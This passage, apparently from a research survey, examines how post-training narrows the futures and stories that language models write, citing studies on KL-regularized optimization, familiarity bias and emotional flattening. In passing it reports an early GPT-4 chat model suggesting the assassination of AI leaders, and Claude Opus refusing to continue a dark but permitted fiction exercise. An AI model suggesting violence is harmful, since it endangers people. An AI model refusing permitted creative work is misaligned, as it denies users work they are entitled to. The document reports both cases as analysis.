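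It's hard to say exactly which parts a model wrote, or which model wrote them. Jessica Taylor's *Is Claude a mystic?* puts the start of the machine-written text at 2024, but an entry for 2020 bears the name of the novelist Anthony Burgess, who died in 1993, so some of the earlier quotations may also be invented. The evidence for which model wrote the text is thin. Pressman's *Commentary On The Turing Apocrypha* includes a review by the chat model Claude Opus 4 that attributes passages on the page, including some about Mu, to code-davinci-002, but chat models can get such details wrong. Taylor also finds it unclear how much of the strangeness of such texts comes from prompting or from selecting the results.

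### Reports on GPT-4 base

OpenAI gave only a few researchers access to the base version of GPT-4. One of them, janus, published notes about the experience in 2023 while still waiting for permission to share the model's outputs, so readers had to rely on janus's descriptions.

janus usually sampled four continuations of 100 tokens each. Often all four were correct and insightful, and more than half of the rejected ones were good enough to bookmark. This is a long way from Rich's 90% rejection rate, though the tasks and judges were different. A better model doesn't make the curator less influential, however. When all four continuations are good, the curator is free to choose entirely by tone or subject, and janus reports mostly choosing by the direction the text was taking.

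Some of the continuations contained what janus calls "ominous warnings" that this was cursed technology that understood itself, or that the interface would end the world. These warnings tended to appear alongside passages describing the text as the output of a language model. janus had not aimed for such passages, but had favoured interesting and consistent continuations, which often led to them. A warning is a natural next step in a story about a machine that knows what it is, so the warnings are poor evidence that the model had reached a view about the dangers of AI.

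The notes also can't show how common the warnings were, because janus had used the model in depth for open-ended writing only twice. The model could be funny, too. Selsam sent Rich some mock newspaper headlines, apparently by GPT-4 base, including one saying that a man killed by a train had a lot on his mind.

janus could steer older base models almost anywhere by choosing continuations, but GPT-4 base was harder to steer this way and sometimes stuck to its first interpretation of a document. It was also more sensitive to flaws in the prefix, and sometimes continued a muddled text with a complaint about the gibberish and then ended the document. When janus prompted it with text by a chat model, it often became as repetitive as a chat model. On this account, a person who wants varied futures from a strong base model has to put more work into the opening.

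Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, described a version that was "totally amoral", but it was a chat model, so its behaviour isn't evidence about base models. OpenAI had already trained it heavily with RLHF to be as helpful as possible, with little or no training to refuse. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field.

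### A chat model given the same quotations

The closest thing to a paired comparison comes from Taylor, who gave the chat model Claude Opus the *Prophecies* quotations up to 2022 and asked it to write more quotes for the years from 2023 on. Taylor then repeatedly asked it to continue.

The first new entries were mild reflections on AI as a mirror of humanity, and in one of them Claude wrote as itself and claimed an inner life. In later entries, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which link up into a single mind and invite humans to dissolve into it. The mind also absorbs the resistance movement that forms against it. In the far future, a "basilisk" (a pattern of information that destroys any mind that takes it in) infects civilizations across galaxies. Finally, Claude declined to continue because the text had become too dark. Taylor suggests this was perhaps due to RLHF or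 to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles.

This is very different from the tidy scenario a chat model would probably write if simply asked for one. A chat model can evidently leave its default style when the document it continues has a strong enough form. Taylor published the whole run, so nobody picked the darkest of four continuations at each step. Only the choice of this run for publication, if there were others, could have biased the result.

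The run doesn't show how base and chat models differ, though. Claude Opus and code-davinci-002 came from different companies and differed in much more than post-training. Claude was also explicitly asked for more quotes. And if some of the quotations dated before 2023 were invented, Claude may have been imitating a base model's writing.

Some of the mysticism may also have come from Claude itself. In an earlier test, Taylor asked Claude Opus to run a text adventure called "Banana Quest". Spiritual themes became noticeable after about 30 messages and constant at around 50, although nothing in the request suggested them. But that story was about healing, renewal and harmony with nature, whereas the same model wrote about engulfment and despair after the *Prophecies* quotations. The dark tone may therefore have come from the document, even if the mysticism came from Claude. This is only a guess,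 because there was just one long run of each kind.

In *What Claude Saw Below*, Luke Nicholls describes a software fault in 2026 that briefly caused Claude Opus 5 to continue unfinished text much as a base model would, instead of writing in its usual role as a chat model. The results were wide-ranging and sometimes disturbing, and they drew on Nicholls's saved memories.

There appears to be no controlled comparison of how base and chat models write about AI futures specifically. A good one would give a base model and the chat model made from it the same openings and settings. The researchers would keep every sample, and raters would not know which model wrote each one.

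Several readers objected to treating Taylor's run as an account of what might happen. One found Claude brilliant at metaphor but terrible at reasoning and continuity, and pointed out that most science fiction doesn't try to predict likely futures either. Another thought that events followed the needs of a story and ignored real-world constraints, and a third started skimming around 2044.

Taylor commented on each entry as if a human futurist had written it, and had many criticisms. One was that the basilisk strikes far too late, because travel between galaxies is so slow compared with thought that any civilization capable of it would have had ages to protect itself. Another was that the metaphysics was not strange enough, because people already have ideas such as the void and the loss of the self. Taylor defended the exercise by arguing that correcting the ideas could lead to good futurism,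 even though they weren't good futurism by themselves.

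## How post-training narrows what a model writes

Post-training turns a model that can continue almost any kind of document into one that almost always answers a request. Developers intend this change, but it also makes the futures described in those answers more alike, which few developers aim for. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which part of the training causes this similarity.

### One speaker and fewer answers

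SFT uses the same penalty as pretraining, $-\ln p$ for each token, but on different text. The training text now consists of requests followed by answers, nearly all in the voice of one polite and knowledgeable assistant, rather than pages by millions of authors. Training lowers the penalty by giving that voice almost all the weight. In the earlier invented example, chatbot-style scenarios described a catastrophe 5% of the time. As the weight of that genre approaches 1, the overall share of catastrophes falls from 19% for the plain opening towards 5%, and the news reports, novels and essays disappear.

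The answers also become narrower in what they are about. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the meaning of an answer from its wording:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{request})=\sum_{\text{meanings}}P(\text{meaning}\mid\text{request})\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{meaning},\text{request})$$

Developers mostly want supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to change how the model expresses a meaning, such as a future in which AI raises wages. But the example answers contain some meanings more often than others, and usually cover fewer than the web does. If nine in ten example answers about the future of work end with new jobs replacing the old ones, the model learns that ending along with the polite tone.

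As this account predicts, Springer and colleagues found that a model's output became less varied as the model fitted its post-training examples more closely, and that adding more examples reduced the variety further.

SFT can also widen a model's range, though, depending on the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the rate for people. A ratio of 2 means that the model effectively chooses among half as many answers as people do. They trained four small chat models on real people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough survey data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and training on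 human solutions moved them towards 1 from both above and below.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model that fits its training data closely enough cannot be much narrower or wider than the data. Survey answers are short, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples a developer would need to teach a model a wide range of long scenarios. Still, a chat model writes a narrow range of futures partly because of what its developers gave it to imitate. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) similarly found in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that machine-written training text preserves more variety when it comes from diverse sources.

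### The KL penalty and its optimum

Preference optimization trains a model to earn a high score instead of imitating text. In RLHF, the score comes from the reward model. Without a constraint, this training can go badly wrong. janus relays an anecdote from Paul Christiano about a model that researchers at OpenAI trained too hard towards positive sentiment while he worked there. The model steered every story it was given to a wedding party.

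The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. The program looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a complete answer to a given request, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer. The reference model, usually a copy of the model after SFT, gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The reward is $r(y)$, so the first sum is the average reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference is penalized.

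The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so people often leave it out and write $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $\propto$ means "proportional to". To show that this is the optimum, the first expression can be rewritten using $\pi^*$ as $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Since $\beta\ln Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$ and the divergence can't fall below zero, the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$.

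The ideal result of RLHF is a reweighted reference model, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one answer scores one point more than another and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5, its odds against the other improve by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that with a weak penalty the optimum is effectively a single answer. A model that gives only one answer may therefore come from training that worked as specified.

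When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, and the odds between the answers are the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. So a good answer that the reference model rarely writes will remain rare compared with an equally good common one.

DPO has the same optimum in theory. Solving the formula for the reward gives $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to one request. The constant cancels when developers compare two of those answers, so they can fit the language model directly to the pairs.

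### Why familiar futures gain

Equal rewards leave the odds alone, so narrowing among equally good answers needs some further cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper better known for the prompting method in its title, propose that the cause is a taste for the familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and trust text that is easy to read. If raters share this taste, the reward contains a bonus for typical text:

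$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term, $r_{\text{true}}(y)$, is how well the answer does its job. The second uses the probability under a base model as a measure of how familiar the text is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

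Among equally good answers, $r_{\text{true}}$ cancels, leaving $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\gamma$. This is the temperature formula with $T=1/\gamma$, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Any positive bias toward familiar text makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the model. The effect should be strongest for open-ended requests, because many answers are then about equally good and familiarity determines which one raters prefer. One example is a request for a scenario set in 2035, since no rater can check which scenario is right.

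Suppose a reference model writes four kinds of future: managed benefit 40% of the time, slow disappointment 30%, concentrated power 20% and catastrophe 10%. Raters find them equally good except that they prefer the familiar, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so $\gamma=3$. The cubes of the four probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which sum to 0.1. Dividing by that sum gives the probabilities after post-training, which are 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%.

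The share of samples that describe a catastrophe falls by nine tenths because catastrophe was the least common future to begin with. This drop would occur even if no rater disliked catastrophes. The chance that twenty samples include at least one catastrophe falls from 88% to 18%.

Raters may dislike dark text as well. If they mark down concentrated power and catastrophe by about $1.4\beta$ each, the odds of each are divided by four. The table compares the two causes.

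| Future | Reference model | Familiarity only | Dark penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed benefit | 40% | 64% | 52% | 69% |
| Slow disappointment | 30% | 27% | 39% | 29% |
| Concentrated power | 20% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 1% | 3% | 0.3% |

Either a penalty on dark text or a preference for familiar text makes the futures brighter on its own, so a researcher can't tell which is responsible by counting catastrophes before and after training. The ratio of managed benefit to slow disappointment is more informative. The penalty leaves it at 4 to 3 because neither future is dark, while the preference for familiar text raises it to 64 to 27.

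A prompt whose typical continuation is catastrophe would distinguish familiarity from the penalty even better. If the 40% and 10% were swapped, familiarity would raise the probability of catastrophe from 40% to 64%, while the penalty would cut it to 18%.

The last column also helps explain an apparent contradiction. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum as GX-Chen and colleagues, but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be too low to help a planner. At 0.3%, someone would need roughly 260 samples for an even chance of seeing one catastrophe.

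The four-futures example treats each kind of future as a single text, so it leaves out the effect of variety within each kind. Suppose two futures each have a 50% chance, but the reference model writes one in 10 equally likely versions and the other in 20. Each version of the more varied future is then half as likely as each version of the other. After cubing, the future with 10 versions rises to 80% and the one with 20 falls to 20%. So a stock future with a standard plot should remain more common after sharpening than a strange one that could unfold in many ways, even if the reference model wrote both equally often.

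### How strong is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. As an answer's probability relative to the other's went from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of getting the higher score rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

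In four preference datasets, several base models also gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of those datasets, so the tendency to prefer the more probable answer isn't confined to human raters.

This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so because it is familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and a well-organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful. So part of $\alpha$ could reflect a preference for better answers.

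The size of the effect is a bigger problem. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula for $\gamma$ needs the log-probability of the whole text, which is the sum over all tokens. For a 300-token answer, a bias of 0.57 on the average is a bias of only 0.0019 on the sum. With $\beta=0.1$, that makes $\gamma$ about 1.02, which would hardly change the four futures. Reaching $\gamma=3$ would take a $\beta$ of about 0.001. That value isn't absurd, since GX-Chen and colleagues use it as their example of a weak penalty, but the measured bias seems to explain severe narrowing of long texts only when the penalty is very weak.

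The derivation also uses one model as both the starting point and the measure of familiarity. The starting point is usually the model after SFT, whereas human raters judge familiarity by what they have read over their lives. If SFT has already made an unusual future common in the model's writing, the raters' preference for familiar text would make that future less common.

### The dispute over RLHF

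Much of the early discussion of mode collapse blamed RLHF because of a mistake about one model, text-davinci-002, which was OpenAI's instruction-tuned model at the time. In late 2022, janus published examples of its odd behaviour. Asked whether bugs are real, the model often replied that there was no one answer and that people must decide for themselves. If janus rewrote part of such a reply and let the model continue, it usually reached the same conclusion again. It also strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number up to 100, while an older base model spread its choices fairly evenly.

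Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 barely changed the replies about bugs, and raising it to 1.9 turned them into nonsense. janus took this as a sign that training had done more than lower the effective temperature. The sensible alternatives had become so improbable that flattening the probabilities produced gibberish before it brought those alternatives back.

janus put all this down to RLHF, and so did many readers. Then several people with reliable knowledge told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation later described the method as SFT on answers written by people and on model answers to which raters had given 7 out of 7. janus corrected the post, apologized for spreading the error and let the observations stand.

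A replication in early 2023 compared the base model code-davinci-002 with two related models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the second of which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The fixation on 97 did not appear in the RLHF model. Across a handful of prompts for random numbers, none of the three models consistently had the narrowest outputs, and on one prompt the base model did. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty might keep an RLHF model close to its starting point, whereas ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

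The replication was a fair objection to blaming RLHF in particular, but it used few prompts and mostly measured the spread of a single number. A model can assign probability to many possible next words and still end every story at a wedding. Some users also found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than text-davinci-002 in other ways, especially away from rhyming verse.

The line between the two methods is also less sharp than their names suggest. If a model's answers have probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and developers keep only those with top marks, Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities of what remains:

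$$P(y\mid\text{top marks})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\times P(\text{top marks}\mid y)$$

This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the probability of a top rating in place of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A model that imitates top-rated answers therefore learns the raters' preferences, including any preference for familiar text. Because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT, its collapse showed that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for collapse, but raters' preferences may still have contributed.

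### Which stage does the damage

To identify which training stage narrows a model's writing, researchers needed models they could inspect at every stage. In an early attempt, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models under controlled conditions and measured each step. They separated the variety in a model's next-token probabilities from the variety in its finished texts, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. The replication had measured only next-token variety. Later researchers cite the paper as attributing the narrowing in creative tasks to the reward step, while others have attributed narrowing in stories to DPO and in reasoning to SFT.

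*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows how all of these could be right. It follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 along three routes from the same base model. The Think route teaches the model to reason at length before answering, and its SFT answers came from only two other models. The Instruct route starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and adds another round of SFT with answers from a wider mix of sources. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

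The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity. The SFT figure for Instruct covers both rounds.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
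| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The same three methods reduced variety at different stages in the two models. Almost all of Think's loss happened during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct, which starts partway along Think's training route, regained a good part of that variety when trained on broader examples, then lost much of it again during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The figures fit that explanation, but two overlapping routes are limited evidence for separating the effect of the data from that of the method.

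SFT can cause a collapse without any RLHF, as the evidence from text-davinci-002 suggested in the 2022 dispute. Preference optimization can also cause a large loss of diversity if the model still has variety to lose, so the replication's finding of no special effect doesn't hold in general. Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause such a loss, since the RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity. However, they were rewarded for things like correct mathematics and working code, not for prose that a rater enjoyed. Their training also had no KL penalty, so the optimum with $\beta$ doesn't describe it.

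Creative writing is the task closest to writing futures. Sixteen stories by the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, and 16 by the final Think or Instruct model amounted to fewer than three. A judge model still preferred the final models' stories more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models' stories were as varied as the base model's but no better. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that collapse persists because each answer looks better on its own, and the loss of variety shows only across many answers.

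This narrowing can be hard to see. On the story task, Think's wording became much more varied while the stories became more alike in meaning. Someone who finds fresh phrasing in each of 16 scenarios for 2035 could easily miss that they tell much the same story. However, a separate test found that Think's stories still contradicted one another on points of fact, so they were not copies.

Post-training reduces diversity partly by removing wrong answers, which is not a real loss. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the drop in diversity remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Nobody can yet tell which scenarios about 2035 are correct, so the same check isn't possible for them. Diversity fell by 78% on a set of questions about contested values, one of the largest losses on the Think route. Questions about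 how AI should be governed are more like those questions than like programming exercises.

### Elias and the lighthouse

A narrower model can settle on content that was uncommon in its pretraining text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers to write a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 results. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

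OLMo 3, one of the four models, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the pretraining text. Even among the nearly 79,000 stories in the post-training data, only 3.8% contained any of them, and many of the other stories were fan fiction or crude comedy. The share was 3.0% in the SFT stories, 8.0% in the DPO stories and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning stories. These figures describe the data rather than the model after each stage, but they make the later stages the more likely source.

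The typicality argument does not easily explain why models favour the name Elias, since a rater who likes familiar names should prefer almost any other. The general optimum explains it better, because it turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose that 1% of a model's stories star Elias before preference optimization, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. If those stories earn 0.36 points more than the rest, for whatever reason, their share rises to 27%. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training favours the stories least likely to cause offence, but leave the question to future work. If they are right, a chat model's stock AI future might also be one that was uncommon in human writing, favoured only because it is unlikely to offend.

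Post-training also narrows what larger models write. Springer and colleagues compared base models with their official chat versions in two families, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). They sampled stories that began "Once upon a time" and had another model label features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. The larger base models wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones, while the larger chat models generally wrote less varied ones, a pattern first reported with the NoveltyBench test. Asking a chat model for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

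Springer and colleagues suggest that a larger model fits its post-training examples more closely, including their narrow range of meanings. They propose labelling documents by meaning during pretraining as a remedy. In these two model families, a planner who switched to a larger chat model to get more varied futures would probably have got less varied ones, even though its base model could produce a wider range.

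## How stories change from the base checkpoint to the chat model

Researchers have studied the stories that base and chat models write more closely than their writing about the future. In the most detailed experiment, the base model's stories were often angrier than people's. The chat model's stories were calmer, but they contained more fear and sadness than the base model's or people's. Whether post-training makes stories less dark therefore depends on whether "dark" refers to anger or to fear and sadness.

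### Four checkpoints finish the same stories

Li and colleagues gave the four OLMo 32B checkpoints the openings of human stories and compared each checkpoint's continuation with the original ending. The openings came from 3,023 stories in *The New Yorker*, an American magazine known for literary fiction; 230 in Tell Me a Story, a collection by writers who worked from prompts in workshops; and 100 on StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

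The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and sampled five continuations from each checkpoint at each cut. They told the tuned models to finish the story at about its original length and in the same style. These long openings establish the characters and much of the mood, so the effects may be larger when a model writes from scratch.

A separate program then labelled each sentence with the best-fitting of 28 emotions. The researchers grouped anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as "conflict". The table shows the percentage of sentences in each main group for the *New Yorker* stories.

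| Emotion | People | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as people did, and the final model wrote less than half as much. Nearly all of that drop came with SFT, while most of the drop in surprise came with DPO. Neutral sentences more than tripled.

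### What "darker" means

Sadness and fear didn't follow the same path. Both were rare in the base model's continuations, reached about the human level after SFT and then rose slightly. Adding up the groups in two ways gives opposite answers about which model is darker:

| What counts as dark | People | Base | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, fear and sadness | 36.6% | 50.8% | 28.9% |
| Fear and sadness only | 16.6% | 4.1% | 21.2% |

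Post-training mainly removed conflict and surprise from the stories. The base model's stories are angrier and more hostile, while the chat model's have more dread and grief, so which seem darker depends on what the reader considers dark.

Each sentence gets one label, which exaggerates the contrast a little, because a sentence that is both angry and sad may count only as angry. The labels also describe how a sentence sounds, not what happens in it, so a quarrel over dinner counts as conflict and a calm report of a massacre could count as neutral.

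The base model's excess of conflict appeared in only one of the three collections:

| Conflict, % of sentences | People | Base | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 20.0 | 46.6 | 7.7 |
| Tell Me a Story | 11.2 | 12.2 | 5.9 |
| StoryStar | 9.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 |

In the other two collections, the base model wrote about as much conflict as people did. The final model wrote roughly half the human amount or less in all three. So the evidence that post-training makes this model's stories less angry is much better than the evidence that the base model's stories are angrier than people's. The base model did write more surprise and curiosity than people in every collection, though.

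The *New Yorker* figures for the base model may also partly reflect poor text. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, against 16 in the originals, and the researchers sampled at a fairly high temperature, 1.2. A very long sentence is more likely to include something angry, and each sentence gets only one label. This can't be the whole explanation, because the base model's sentences were also much longer than people's in the workshop stories, where its level of conflict was normal.

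### Rhythm and style

Li and colleagues also measured how evenly a story moves from one subject to another. They turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance between each sentence and the next. They then divided the spread of these jumps by their average size:

$$\text{unevenness}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the jumps}}{\text{average jump}}$$

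This ratio is about $0.117/1.133=0.10$ for people and $0.095/1.167=0.08$ for the final model. The final model's stories move in steps of more equal size, but they don't move more slowly, because their average jump is slightly larger.

In one example from the paper, a person's story has a snorkeller floating in gentle waves and wishing the moment would last. Then the boat's bell clangs for lunch, ending the swim. In the final model's story, a shadow moves across the sand instead, and the suspense builds steadily from there.

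For the *New Yorker* stories, style varied about six times as much between the base model's continuations as between people's. This ratio fell to 0.84 after SFT and about 0.5 after RLVR. The base model's ratio is high partly because its continuations are short, which makes the measurements noisier. It fell to 2.5 when the researchers used the same number of sentences from every text. In a separate analysis of the workshop and StoryStar stories, the base model's style varied slightly less than people's.

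Comparing a model's continuations of the same opening with each other is more useful for judging range. Across five continuations, the final model's style varied only 0.43 times as much as the base model's. The largest drop came between SFT and DPO, where the texts were of similar length, so length doesn't explain it. This doesn't measure how much the events varied.

The final model also responded less to the kind of story it was continuing. The share of sentences with conflict or surprise differed between collections by up to 17.8 percentage points in the human endings, but by 3.3 points in the final model's. Differences in style between the collections almost disappeared, although the model was told to keep each story's style. If the same holds for accounts of 2035, changing the opening from a newspaper article to a literary novel would change the future a chat model describes much less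 than the future a base model describes.

### The prompt and other models

The tuned models differed from the base model in both prompt and training. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave the base model the tuned models' instruction as plain text, followed by the story.

For the *New Yorker* stories, the instruction lowered the share of sentences with conflict or surprise from 79% to 69%. SFT lowered it to 37%, and the later stages lowered it to about 21%, so the instruction explains only a small part of the change in emotion. The instruction also didn't make the rhythm more even.

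For style, however, the instruction alone cut the base model's variation between stories from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7, close to the 0.5 measured after SFT. Most of the apparent effect of SFT on style in this collection could therefore come from the prompt, though the instruction had little effect on style in the other two collections. Putting a polite request at the top of a base model's prompt may narrow its writing without any post-training.

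The researchers repeated the main comparison with three other pairs of base and chat models. The table gives the share of sentences with conflict or surprise, first for the base model and then for the chat model, with the figure for people in brackets.

| Model | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 79% → 21% (41%) | 45% → 20% (27%) | 33% → 17% (23%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 39% (41%) | 44% → 29% (25%) | 30% → 29% (23%) |
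| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 35% (37%) | 58% → 56% (25%) | 57% → 56% (23%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% → 33% (33%) | 48% → 28% (25%) | 47% → 25% (23%) |

Every base model's stories had more conflict and surprise than people's, and every chat model's stories had less than its base version's. But only OLMo's chat model fell well below the human level. The other chat models came close to the human level on the *New Yorker* stories and stayed above it on the rest, where Llama barely changed from its base version. OLMo's particular training may therefore explain why its chat model fell so low.

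Rhythm became more even in all nine new comparisons, though the change was tiny in two Gemma comparisons. Variation in style fell in five of the nine and rose in four.

The study didn't collect readers' opinions of the continuations, so it doesn't show whether people would find the final model's stories flat. The emotion program also misclassified about a third of test sentences when sorting them into conflict, surprise, neutral and everything else. Li and colleagues calculate that such errors would make people and models look more alike than they are, so the true gaps may be larger.

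### Whether this is just good editing

An editor also cuts excess emotion, smooths out wandering passages and makes the style consistent. Perhaps post-training does the same for a base model that overwrites.

Li and colleagues give two answers. One is that the final model passes the human level and ends up farther from people than the base model was. Their *New Yorker* figures only partly support this. Conflict was 27 points above the human level in the base model and 12 points below it in the final one, while surprise went from 11.5 points above to 8 below. Post-training overcorrected on both but still brought the model closer to people. The final model ended up farther away only for neutral sentences, by less than a point.

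If post-training is a kind of editing, it moves stories towards ordinary amateur fiction and away from the professionally edited stories in the *New Yorker*. On the paper's measure, the final model's distance from the *New Yorker* stories roughly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.52, while its distance from the amateur workshop stories fell from 0.09 to 0.02.

Magazine stories and workshop stories differ in much more than editing, so comparing them isn't a direct test. Comparing drafts before and after human editing would be fairer. But the reply about editing concerns the quality of a single story. Even if every change improved its story, an editor who gave five different drafts the same voice would still have reduced their range.

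### What judges preferred

West and Potts ran poetry contests with human judges to compare a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model with two chat models made from it. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), they took five poems from each model. The judges compared the poems in pairs, with separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each contest had 15 poems and 60 comparisons.

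| Contests won, out of four | Base | Meta's chat model | Tulu chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred overall | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The base model's original poem about coffee describes chemicals rushing through the brain's receptors, while the chat models' poems are about a rich aroma and the start of the day.

Judges' preferences correlated more with pleasantness than with originality. The average rank correlation with preference was 0.34 for pleasantness and −0.08 for originality, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and about 0 means they are unrelated. West and Potts suggest that this is why the two qualities changed differently from the base model to the chat model, since developers train chat models on people's preferences.

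The result for originality is stronger than the one for pleasantness. If all the poems had been equally good, the base model would have had a one in three chance of winning each contest. Its chance of winning all four would have been about 1%:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4=\tfrac{1}{81}\approx0.012$$

Its chance of winning none would have been about 20% ($(2/3)^4$), so the base model's failure to win for pleasantness could easily be luck.

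A contest also rewards variety, because only the best poem counts and a model can win even if most of its poems are poor. The base model won one of the preference contests, yet its median rank across them was 10.5 out of 15. Someone who samples futures from a base model and keeps the best is in a similar position to these judges, unlike someone who needs every sample to be readable.

### How alike the stories are

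*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares the plots of stories that people and ten chat models wrote from 44 prompts on a Reddit forum where amateurs post short stories. For each prompt, it uses two human stories and two generated by each model.

They then showed a judge three stories written for the same prompt. One was the reference, and the judge chose which of the other two had the more similar narrative. If authorship made no difference, the judge would choose each one half the time.

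People judged 100 such sets of three stories. When one model wrote the reference and the candidates came from a different model and a person, the judges chose the model's story as closer to the reference 91% of the time. When the same model wrote the reference and one candidate, they chose that candidate over the human story in all seven cases. More surprisingly, when a person wrote the reference, they chose a model's story over another person's in eight of 11 cases.

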